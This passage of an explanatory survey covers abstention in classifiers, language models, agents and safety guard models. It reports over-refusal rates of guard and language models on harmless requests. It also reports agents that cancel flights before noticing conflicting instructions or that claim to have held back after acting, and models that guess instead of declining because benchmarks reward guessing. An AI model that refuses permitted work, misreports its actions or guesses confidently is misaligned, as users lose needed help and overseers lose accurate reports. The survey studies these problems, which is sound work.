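| Small network | Unadjusted | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Unadjusted | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.026 |
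| WideResNet-50 | Unadjusted | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. The ensembles reduced the gap by 16% to 24%, though an ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to train and run. Self-adaptive training reduced it by 6% to 15%. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced it by 62%, although part of that reduction reflects higher accuracy.

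Calibration is still useful for setting the cut-offs, because Chow's and Yao's rules need accurate probabilities. Temperature scaling helps the owner find the right point on the curve, while a better ranking improves the curve. Some calibration methods harm the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in an interval the same score, so any choice among those cases is random.

A developer can check whether a better ranking is possible by training a second network to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second network predicts them better than the first one's own confidence does, that confidence leaves out some usable information. Rabanser and Papernot tried this on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 the second network gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100 it gained substantially over ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence, but hardly at all over ensembles or self-adaptive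 training. On a set of car photographs, the ensemble was the only method it barely improved on. A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one, because a different second network might have predicted the mistakes better.

### A cut-off with an error guarantee

The curve describes a test set, but the classifier's owner may need a limit on errors in future cases. Rabanser and Papernot list Clopper–Pearson bounds, a statistical method from 1934, among the tools for setting cautious cut-offs. To use them, the owner fixes the cut-off, collects new labelled cases, counts the errors among the cases the classifier accepts and calculates how high the true selective risk could plausibly be.

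The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true selective risk were 2%, each accepted case would have a 98% chance of being right, and the chance of getting n of them all right would be 0.98ⁿ. For n = 149, this is 4.9%, and it would be even lower if the risk were higher. So if a classifier gets all of 149 accepted cases right, the owner can state with 95% confidence that its selective risk is at most 2%. With 148 cases, the chance is 5.03%, so 148 is slightly too few.

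Any errors raise the number of cases needed for the same limit:

| Errors among the accepted cases | Accepted cases needed for a 2% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

The 149 cases must all be ones the classifier accepted. At 70% coverage, the owner would need to label about 213 cases to get that many, or could run the classifier first and label only the cases it accepts. A single error among the 149 would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 2% to 3.1%.

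The 95% means that if the true selective risk is above 2%, the procedure will wrongly approve the cut-off at most one time in twenty. The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Even a poor similarity score can pass if the cut-off is strict enough, but coverage will be low because meeting the 2% limit will require abstaining on many cases.

The owner needs to test the cut-off on different cases from those used to choose it. Otherwise, in the ranking of ten pairs, the owner could place the cut-off just above the first error and report no errors in the two accepted pairs. Any ranking that starts with a right answer would pass such a test.

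An owner who compares several cut-offs on the same fresh cases has to correct for the extra chances of a false approval. If each of ten unsafe cut-offs has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs. Each of the ten is then tested at 0.5%, and passing takes 263 accepted cases without an error instead of 149.

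The owner can avoid dividing the 5% among the tests by deciding their order in advance. The owner starts with the strictest cut-off, moves to looser ones as long as each passes, and stops at the first failure. The owner can approve an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, a failure at a strict cut-off rules out all the looser ones, even if some of them would have passed.

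A three-way system also needs a separate error limit for each of its definite answers. A program could meet a 2% limit overall while getting 10% of its "like" answers wrong, if it rarely gave that answer. To be 95% confident that the error rates among "like" answers and among "unlike" answers are both within 2%, the owner can test each limit at the 2.5% significance level. This takes 183 error-free answers of each kind.

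### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. It keeps every answer that passes a plausibility threshold chosen to meet that rate.

The owner of a face-matching program could take 99 labelled pairs and record how implausible the program rated each right answer, measured as 1 minus the probability it assigned to that answer. The owner then finds the 95th smallest of these values. If a new pair comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so the chance that it lies above the 95th smallest is at most 5%.

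Suppose this value is 0.7. The method then keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A pair with a 0.8 probability of being alike gets only "like". A pair at 0.6 gets both "like" and "unlike", because "unlike" has a probability of 0.4. If the program treats a set with both answers as "undecided", its undecided band runs from 0.3 to 0.7. With a very accurate program, the minimum probability can rise above 0.5, which leaves some pairs with no answer.

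The owner can also do the calculation separately for alike and unlike pairs, which gives two independent cut-offs. One limits the share of alike pairs for which the program rules out "like", and the other limits the share of unlike pairs for which it rules out "unlike". Fellegi and Sunter's error limits have the same form.

The conformal guarantee does not limit selective risk. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all the errors fall on the other cases. Suppose the program leaves 800 of 1,000 pairs undecided and 50 sets miss the right answer. The overall error rate is the guaranteed 5%, but all 50 errors are among the other 200 pairs, where the error rate is 25%. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) point out in *The Margin Knows the Background* that the term "coverage" can also mislead, because in conformal prediction it means the share of sets that contain the right answer,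 not the share of cases that get a definite one.

The 5% in the conformal guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of 99 labelled pairs. An unlucky set can give a cut-off with a higher error rate. The test with 149 accepted cases limits the chance of approving a bad cut-off, but it needs more cases for the same error limit.

Both guarantees require new cases that resemble the labelled ones, and both describe an average. If 80% of the photographs a program accepts are clear, a selective risk of 2% might mean that it is wrong on 0.5% of the clear ones and 8% of the blurred ones, which is four times the average. An automated evaluator can have the same kind of guarantee if people label the fresh cases.

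### Who gets the errors and the abstentions?

The same averaging can hide differences between groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary selective classifiers on five datasets in which the classifier could learn a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water, so the classifier may classify the bird by its background. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lung already have a chest tube. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

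Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the group with the lowest accuracy less than the others or harmed it. On MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the classifier answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.

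Jones and colleagues explain this by how confidence is distributed. They score each answer by its confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with scores closest to zero on both sides. If a group's scores form a bell curve centred above zero, this removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and accuracy rises. If the curve is centred below zero, it removes a larger share of the right answers, and accuracy falls.

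Suppose two groups have bell curves of the same width, and the classifier is right on 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If it abstains on every answer within one standard deviation of zero, accuracy rises to 93% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. It answers 47% of the first group and 33% of the second.

When a classifier abstains, a group can fall further behind the others even if its accuracy is above 50%. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did considerably worse on the worst group. When the researchers trained the classifiers to minimise the worst group's loss, abstaining improved accuracy in every group, although small differences remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. This training requires group labels, which developers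 often do not have.

Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known shortcuts, so their results show what can happen but not how often. Later work has found a less regular pattern. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that abstaining clearly reduced error rates but had an unreliable effect on whether groups have the same error rates and whether they receive positive predictions equally often. Its effect on both measures of fairness resembled that of abstaining at random. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) repeats the warning that abstention can widen disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) proposes a classifier that can also abstain because a prediction appears unfair.

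Sahoo and colleagues examined how the choice of score affects the groups. They used three models that classify a photograph by its similarity to written descriptions, such as "a photo of a waterbird". They compared two scores, the highest similarity and the margin between the two highest similarities. They set each cut-off so that overall coverage was about 80%, then measured how far coverage fell below the overall figure in the group answered least often.

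On Waterbirds, this shortfall was 13 to 22 percentage points with the margin and 4 to 6 points with the highest similarity. The margin was sensitive to the background and changed when the researchers moved the same bird from land to water. But using the highest similarity raised overall selective risk by 1.5 to 2.3 points and did not clearly reduce errors in the worst group.

On NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, the highest similarity was a poor choice of score. It raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it did not make coverage more even. With either score, the worst setting did not fare clearly worse than if the same errors had been spread at random. Whether abstention disadvantages a group therefore depends on the data and the score, so a developer has to measure it each time.

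Equal coverage alone is a poor target, because a classifier can achieve it by abstaining at random. Sahoo and colleagues therefore tested whether the highest similarity did better than mixtures of the margin and random noise. It did on Waterbirds, but on NICO++, for one of the three models, some mixture was at least as good on both coverage and errors.

Developers who know the groups can test the guarantee in each one. To show, with 95% confidence overall, that selective risk is at most 2% in each of five groups, they would need 228 accepted cases without an error from every group, or 1,140 in total. They would need only 149 to test the average alone.

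## Do language models decline questions they cannot answer?

A classifier abstains only if its developers add a rule for doing so, but a language model can write "I don't know", ask what the user meant, or point out that a question is based on a mistake. These all count as abstaining, which is different from refusing a request because the answer could cause harm.

A model may be unable to answer a question for different reasons. "Who won the 2030 World Cup?" has no answer yet. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is underspecified, since the user might mean the country or the US state. A question about a little-known scientist's birthday has a definite answer, but the model may not have learned it. Researchers can label the first two kinds of question once and use them to test any model. For the third kind, they have to check each model's answers, because models differ in what they have learned.

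### Why guessing pays

Language models often invent an answer instead of declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading is partly to blame. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than declining and may score better, as is also true when inconclusive verdicts count as errors. For example, a model that guesses 3,650 people's birthdays at random can expect to get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, which scores about 10 points more than declining every time.

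Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which declining may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other widely used benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's own summary of the argument, gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

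| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone o4-mini comes first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

### A penalty for wrong answers

An examiner can discourage guessing by deducting λ points for a wrong answer, while still giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is then

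p − (1 − p)λ

This is above 0 when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3, though they print 2. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. One that is 70% sure can expect −0.2 points, so it should decline. This is Chow's rule in another form, because declining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1/(1 − t) points less.

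Applied to the SimpleQA results, these penalties give the following points per 100 questions:

| t | Penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |

The order reverses once t exceeds about 0.04. But at t = 0.5 a model that declined every question would outscore both, because even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 of the 48 questions it answered. Either model might have declined more often if its instructions had mentioned a penalty.

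Kalai and colleagues propose stating t in each question's instructions so that a model can adjust to it. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how cautious each developer made its model. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few separate tests for invented facts would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

The examples of adoption so far come from new, specialised tests. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, has an index that scores wrong guesses below abstentions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4, equivalent to t = 0.8, to products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It does not disclose the penalty to the products, in order to measure the behaviour that customers get.

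A reward for abstaining can be too small to remove the incentive to guess. *VB* (2026), a test of what is visible in photographs, gives 0.25 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. A right answer scores the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. With two possible answers, a model that guesses at random with a stated confidence of 1 scores 0.5 points on average, twice the score for abstaining.

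Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-chosen penalty has limits. Grading a biography as simply right or wrong hides whether it contains one small error or ten serious ones. If a user asks about phones and the model describes mobiles, the examiner cannot tell from the question whether the user meant landlines. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error causes, but that harm varies between uses, so any threshold t in a general benchmark is somewhat arbitrary.

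### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering almost every question, even on HLE, a very hard academic exam.

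A simple program can decide whether to give a model's answer by asking for the model's confidence and discarding the answer if that confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models that Wang and colleagues list. However, every score remained below zero, so declining every question would still have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's, for example, averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

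Developers can also train a model to follow a stated t, although an early attempt failed. He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In this kind of training, the model generates several responses to a question, each response receives a reward, and those with above-average rewards are made more likely. A common version, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

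Suppose two of four responses are wrong and the other two decline. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. This happens in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups had only one or two different rewards.

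He and colleagues leave out the division. They also gradually scale down the rewards for high values of t during training, to stop the largest penalties from dominating. They tested the method on two Qwen3 models. When they raised t from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

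On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the method mostly failed. The accuracy of the larger model's answers fell short of t by 37 percentage points on average, about the same as for a model trained without any reward for abstaining. The larger model still scored better overall than that one because it declined more often.

### Do repeated answers agree?

A model's owner can also look for signs of guessing, without retraining the model, by asking the same question several times. A model that has learned a fact should usually give the same answer, while guesses should vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong.

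Since two answers can have the same meaning in different words, a program has to compare their meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a method for this in 2024, called semantic entropy. The program first draws several answers to the same question. A second model then reads them in pairs and decides whether one answer entails the other (implies that it is true), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The program then measures how widely the answers scatter across the groups:

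entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the share of answers in the first group, s₂ the share in the second, and so on. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree. The program abstains if the entropy exceeds a cut-off.

Suppose that a model gives five answers to the question of when a bridge opened:

- "It opened in 1932."
- "The bridge opened in 1932."
- "The opening was in 1932."
- "It opened in May 1932."
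- "It opened in 1936."

The first three answers entail one another, so they form a group. The fourth entails them, but they do not entail it because they do not give the month, so it forms its own group. The fifth contradicts the rest and also forms its own group. The groups' shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.95. This is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the program abstains. If it required entailment in only one direction, the fourth answer would join the first three, the entropy would fall to 0.50, and the program would answer "1932".

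"Neutral" is a definite judgement here, because "It opened in 1932" leaves the month open, and the second model can give that label a high probability. The model has no label for abstaining when the relation between two sentences is unclear. If it gives "entails" a probability of 0.36 and the other two labels 0.32 each, it still outputs "entails". "Neutral" and "contradicts" have the same effect on the grouping, since either label keeps two answers in separate groups. The method abstains only at the end, when the entropy exceeds the cut-off.

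The test misses a mistake that the model repeats. If all five answers were "1936", the entropy would be 0 and the program would give the wrong year. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, although the word has one. Two groups can have an entropy of at most 0.69, so a cut-off of 0.7 would accept these answers but reject the ones about the bridge, even though four of those agreed on the year. Drawing more answers would not help if the model kept giving the same two numbers.

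The method can also miss an underspecified question. A model that always takes "Georgia" to mean the country will answer "Tbilisi" every time.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and some asked about matters of opinion or news more recent than the model's training data. Others lacked a necessary detail. For example, a question might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary exam problems and deleted the information before the final question.

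The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. That share ranged from nearly all in a set of "known unknowns" to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, and Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

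Kirichenko and colleagues also studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. They compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. They often invented the missing information. In some cases, doubt appeared in the written steps but not in the final answer. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no better, and worse on one dataset.

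Rewards for correct answers may explain part of this. Tülu 3's developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training, and abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the incentive argument, although the evidence comes from one family of models. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when their instructions described the situations in which they should abstain, and needless abstentions did not increase much.

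### Does search help?

Searching should help a model that has not learned a fact, but it cannot settle a question that has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi-K2, on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Each model answered once from memory and once with up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

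Xie and colleagues report that, with search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell by more than half. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly. For most of these models, search therefore raised accuracy much more than it lowered abstention.

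Underspecified questions were the hardest both with and without search. The models abstained on 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a search can find the capitals of both the country and the US state, but it can't determine which one the user meant. Models abstained more often when the retrieved pages included evidence that the question had no answer.

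### Agents that should hold back

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as e-mail or a booking system, to carry out tasks. If it abstains too late, it may already have done something it cannot undo. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records, that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification.

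An agent gets a pair right only if it acts on the first task and refuses the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability r gets r(1 − r) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest of which, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were available by May 2026:

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Both tasks in a pair |
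|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models scored almost the same, but one completed more tasks and the other held back more reliably. If success on one task in a pair were independent of success on the other, the average pair score would be about 0.806 × 0.591, or 47.6%. The actual figure is slightly lower, so an agent that can do a task is no more likely to recognise when it should not do it.

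Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting 67% of those pairs right, and worst when the evidence conflicted, getting 28% right. They were no more likely to abstain from tasks that changed something, such as sending money or deleting a file, than from tasks that only required a report.

When agents should have held back, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they neither held back nor refused. In 17.8% they avoided the harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong, and in the remaining 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have held back. Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models, for instance, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

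When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information, so more evidence would often not have helped.

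## Should a refusal system have a middle category?

A language model may also decline because its answer could cause harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks conversations for harmful content. A guard model can block a request before it reaches the language model, or block the response before it reaches the user. If the category is "harmful", "unsafe" means "like" and "safe" means "unlike". Some guard models also have a middle label.

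### Blocking too much and blocking too little

A guard model can wrongly refuse a harmless request or let a harmful one through. A test with only harmful requests cannot detect wrongful refusals, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. A test called XSTest therefore includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, alongside harmful ones.

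Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured both errors on about 1,400 items from seven tests, including XSTest. About half the items were harmful. Hu tested four guard models and six general-purpose language models, with a few other models for comparison. These are the results for five of the general-purpose models:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
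| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Each of the four guard models flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the six language models' average of 32.9%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses come from a narrower definition of "harmful" rather than poor detection.

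Which filter is better depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, Gemma would flag 2,693 harmless requests and miss seven or eight harmful ones. OLMo would flag 970 harmless requests and miss 54 harmful ones. Gemma would be the better choice only if missing a harmful request were at least 37 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Both models would probably flag fewer harmless requests in ordinary use, since the tests contain many deliberately difficult items.

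### How Qwen3Guard learned the label "controversial"

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models, built by Alibaba's Qwen team, that label each request or response "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" means that whether the content is harmful depends on the context, or that it might count as harmful in some applications but not in others.

The team had few examples of controversial content, so it created the label from data already marked safe or unsafe. It split the data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the team changed the label to "controversial". It repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to correct labelling errors.

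The proportion of safe examples in the training data affects how readily a model calls something unsafe. Suppose a well-calibrated model trained on the original data gives a request a 60% probability of being unsafe, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the safe examples would halve the odds to 0.75, so the model would answer "safe". Doubling the unsafe examples instead would raise the odds to 3, so it would answer "unsafe". The two models would disagree on every request with an original probability between 1/3 and 2/3. In this idealised case, the method is equivalent to setting two cut-offs on one score.

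The report is inconsistent about which model is strict. It first states that doubling the safe examples makes a model more permissive, as in the calculation above. It then calls the model with extra safe examples "Strict" and the one with extra unsafe examples "Loose", and describes the strict model as more likely to answer "unsafe". The names or the proportions are probably swapped. This would not change which items became controversial, because an item is controversial when the two models disagree, whichever one is called strict.

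The method finds cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but it doesn't show why they are there. Two versions of one model may disagree because companies have different policies on a topic, or because the request is too vague to classify. The definition of "controversial" fits the first reason better than the second.

### Two policies, two sets of scores

To test Qwen3Guard on data with only two labels, the team counted "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. It reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags):

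F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 does not show which kind of error a filter makes more often. If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful requests and flags 30 harmless ones, its F1 is 0.82. A filter that catches 70 and flags one harmless request also scores 0.82.

These are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, of the model with 8 billion parameters on English requests:

| Test | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
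|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The report's average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test. Using either mode for every test gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an earlier guard model, PolyGuard. The higher figure is relevant to an operator who knows which mode matches its policy. But the team used the test results to choose the modes, and the competing models' scores did not benefit from such a choice.

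The large differences on the first three tests suggest that the middle label captures differences in policy. According to the report, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have permissive standards, while Aegis has a strict one. The choice of mode mattered much less for responses, where the two modes differed by an average of 1.8 points across seven tests, compared with 7.5 points for requests. The Qwen team suggests that some test designers allow borderline requests because they expect the language model to answer them safely, while others prefer to block them at the start.

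Aegis also has a middle label, "Needs Caution". *AEGIS* (2024) describes guard models that can give a cautionary label in grey areas instead of blocking a request outright. *Aegis2.0* (2025) instructs annotators to use "Needs Caution" when they are unsure or lack context, so the label mixes doubtful cases with mildly risky ones.

Researchers differ on whether to count this label as safe or unsafe. *Aegis2.0* counts it as safe in its experiments. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) counts it as unsafe when evaluating models on the original Aegis data. If the Qwen team also counted it as unsafe, that would explain part of strict mode's advantage on Aegis.

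An operator who can only allow or block content has to make the same conversion. NVIDIA, which developed Aegis, also offers a "defensive" guard model that treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA uses this model to check requests for its video generator. The user gets an error message instead of a video whether the request is unsafe or only falls under "Needs Caution".

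### A score for several policies

A single score with an adjustable cut-off could also serve operators with different policies. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 requests and 2,000 responses. Human annotators had sorted these into five levels of severity, using a language model's suggestions. A strict policy allowed only benign items, a moderate policy also allowed low-severity items, and a loose policy allowed moderate-severity items as well.

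Ding and colleagues gave every open guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" a separate cut-off for each policy. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. One possible reason is that a model trained to recognise any violation may score a crude insult and a bomb recipe as equally likely to be unsafe. If both score 0.99, no cut-off can allow the insult and block the recipe.

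Some of the decline comes from the F1 measure itself. Half the items are unsafe under the strict policy, but only a quarter are under the loose one. A filter that catches 90% of unsafe items and flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict policy and 0.82 under the loose one, although its error rates are the same.

Ding and colleagues trained their own guard model, FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100. They suggest cut-offs of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. A request that scores 50 is unsafe under the strict and moderate policies but safe under the loose one. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) takes a similar approach with a guard model for text and images that gives both a five-level label and a continuous score.

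FlexGuard scores from 20 to 60 mark cases on which operators may disagree. An individual operator may have no doubt about them, because its policy sets a single cut-off. The undecided band in the cost derivation instead covers cases that one operator does better not to decide. Like the owner of a semantic cache, an operator benefits from its own middle category only if it can respond to those cases differently.

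### A partial answer

A refusal system can answer only the safe part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Its example is a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, which could come from a fireworks professional or someone planning an attack. An earlier model, o3, gave full specifications in response to one wording and refused another that asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications but recommended safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

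The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a "safe completion" with only general information, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then generates its own responses and receives a reward for each:

reward = safety × helpfulness

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers. For a request like the one about pyrotechnics, the scores might be:

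| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| General information | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Refusal without explanation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

For a harmless question, a full answer could score 1 on both measures, so the model has no reason to hold back.

A partial answer reduces the need to guess the user's intentions, because the information is meant to be safe whoever receives it. The test in OpenAI's policy is whether a response would make harmful action materially easier. The model still has to refuse if the user states a harmful aim.

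Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the model trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful for harmless and unclear requests, and over one point more helpful on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

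These results come from the developer and do not include a rate of wrongful refusals. A bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score, 1, while a refusal that adds safety advice gets 2. The average score can therefore rise even if the model refuses just as many requests. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes making refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing the boundary between answering and refusing.

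Partial answers can also hide wrongful refusals. If a licensed fireworks professional needs the specifications but gets general advice, a test that counts only outright refusals would record no error. A better test would check whether harmless users received the information they needed.

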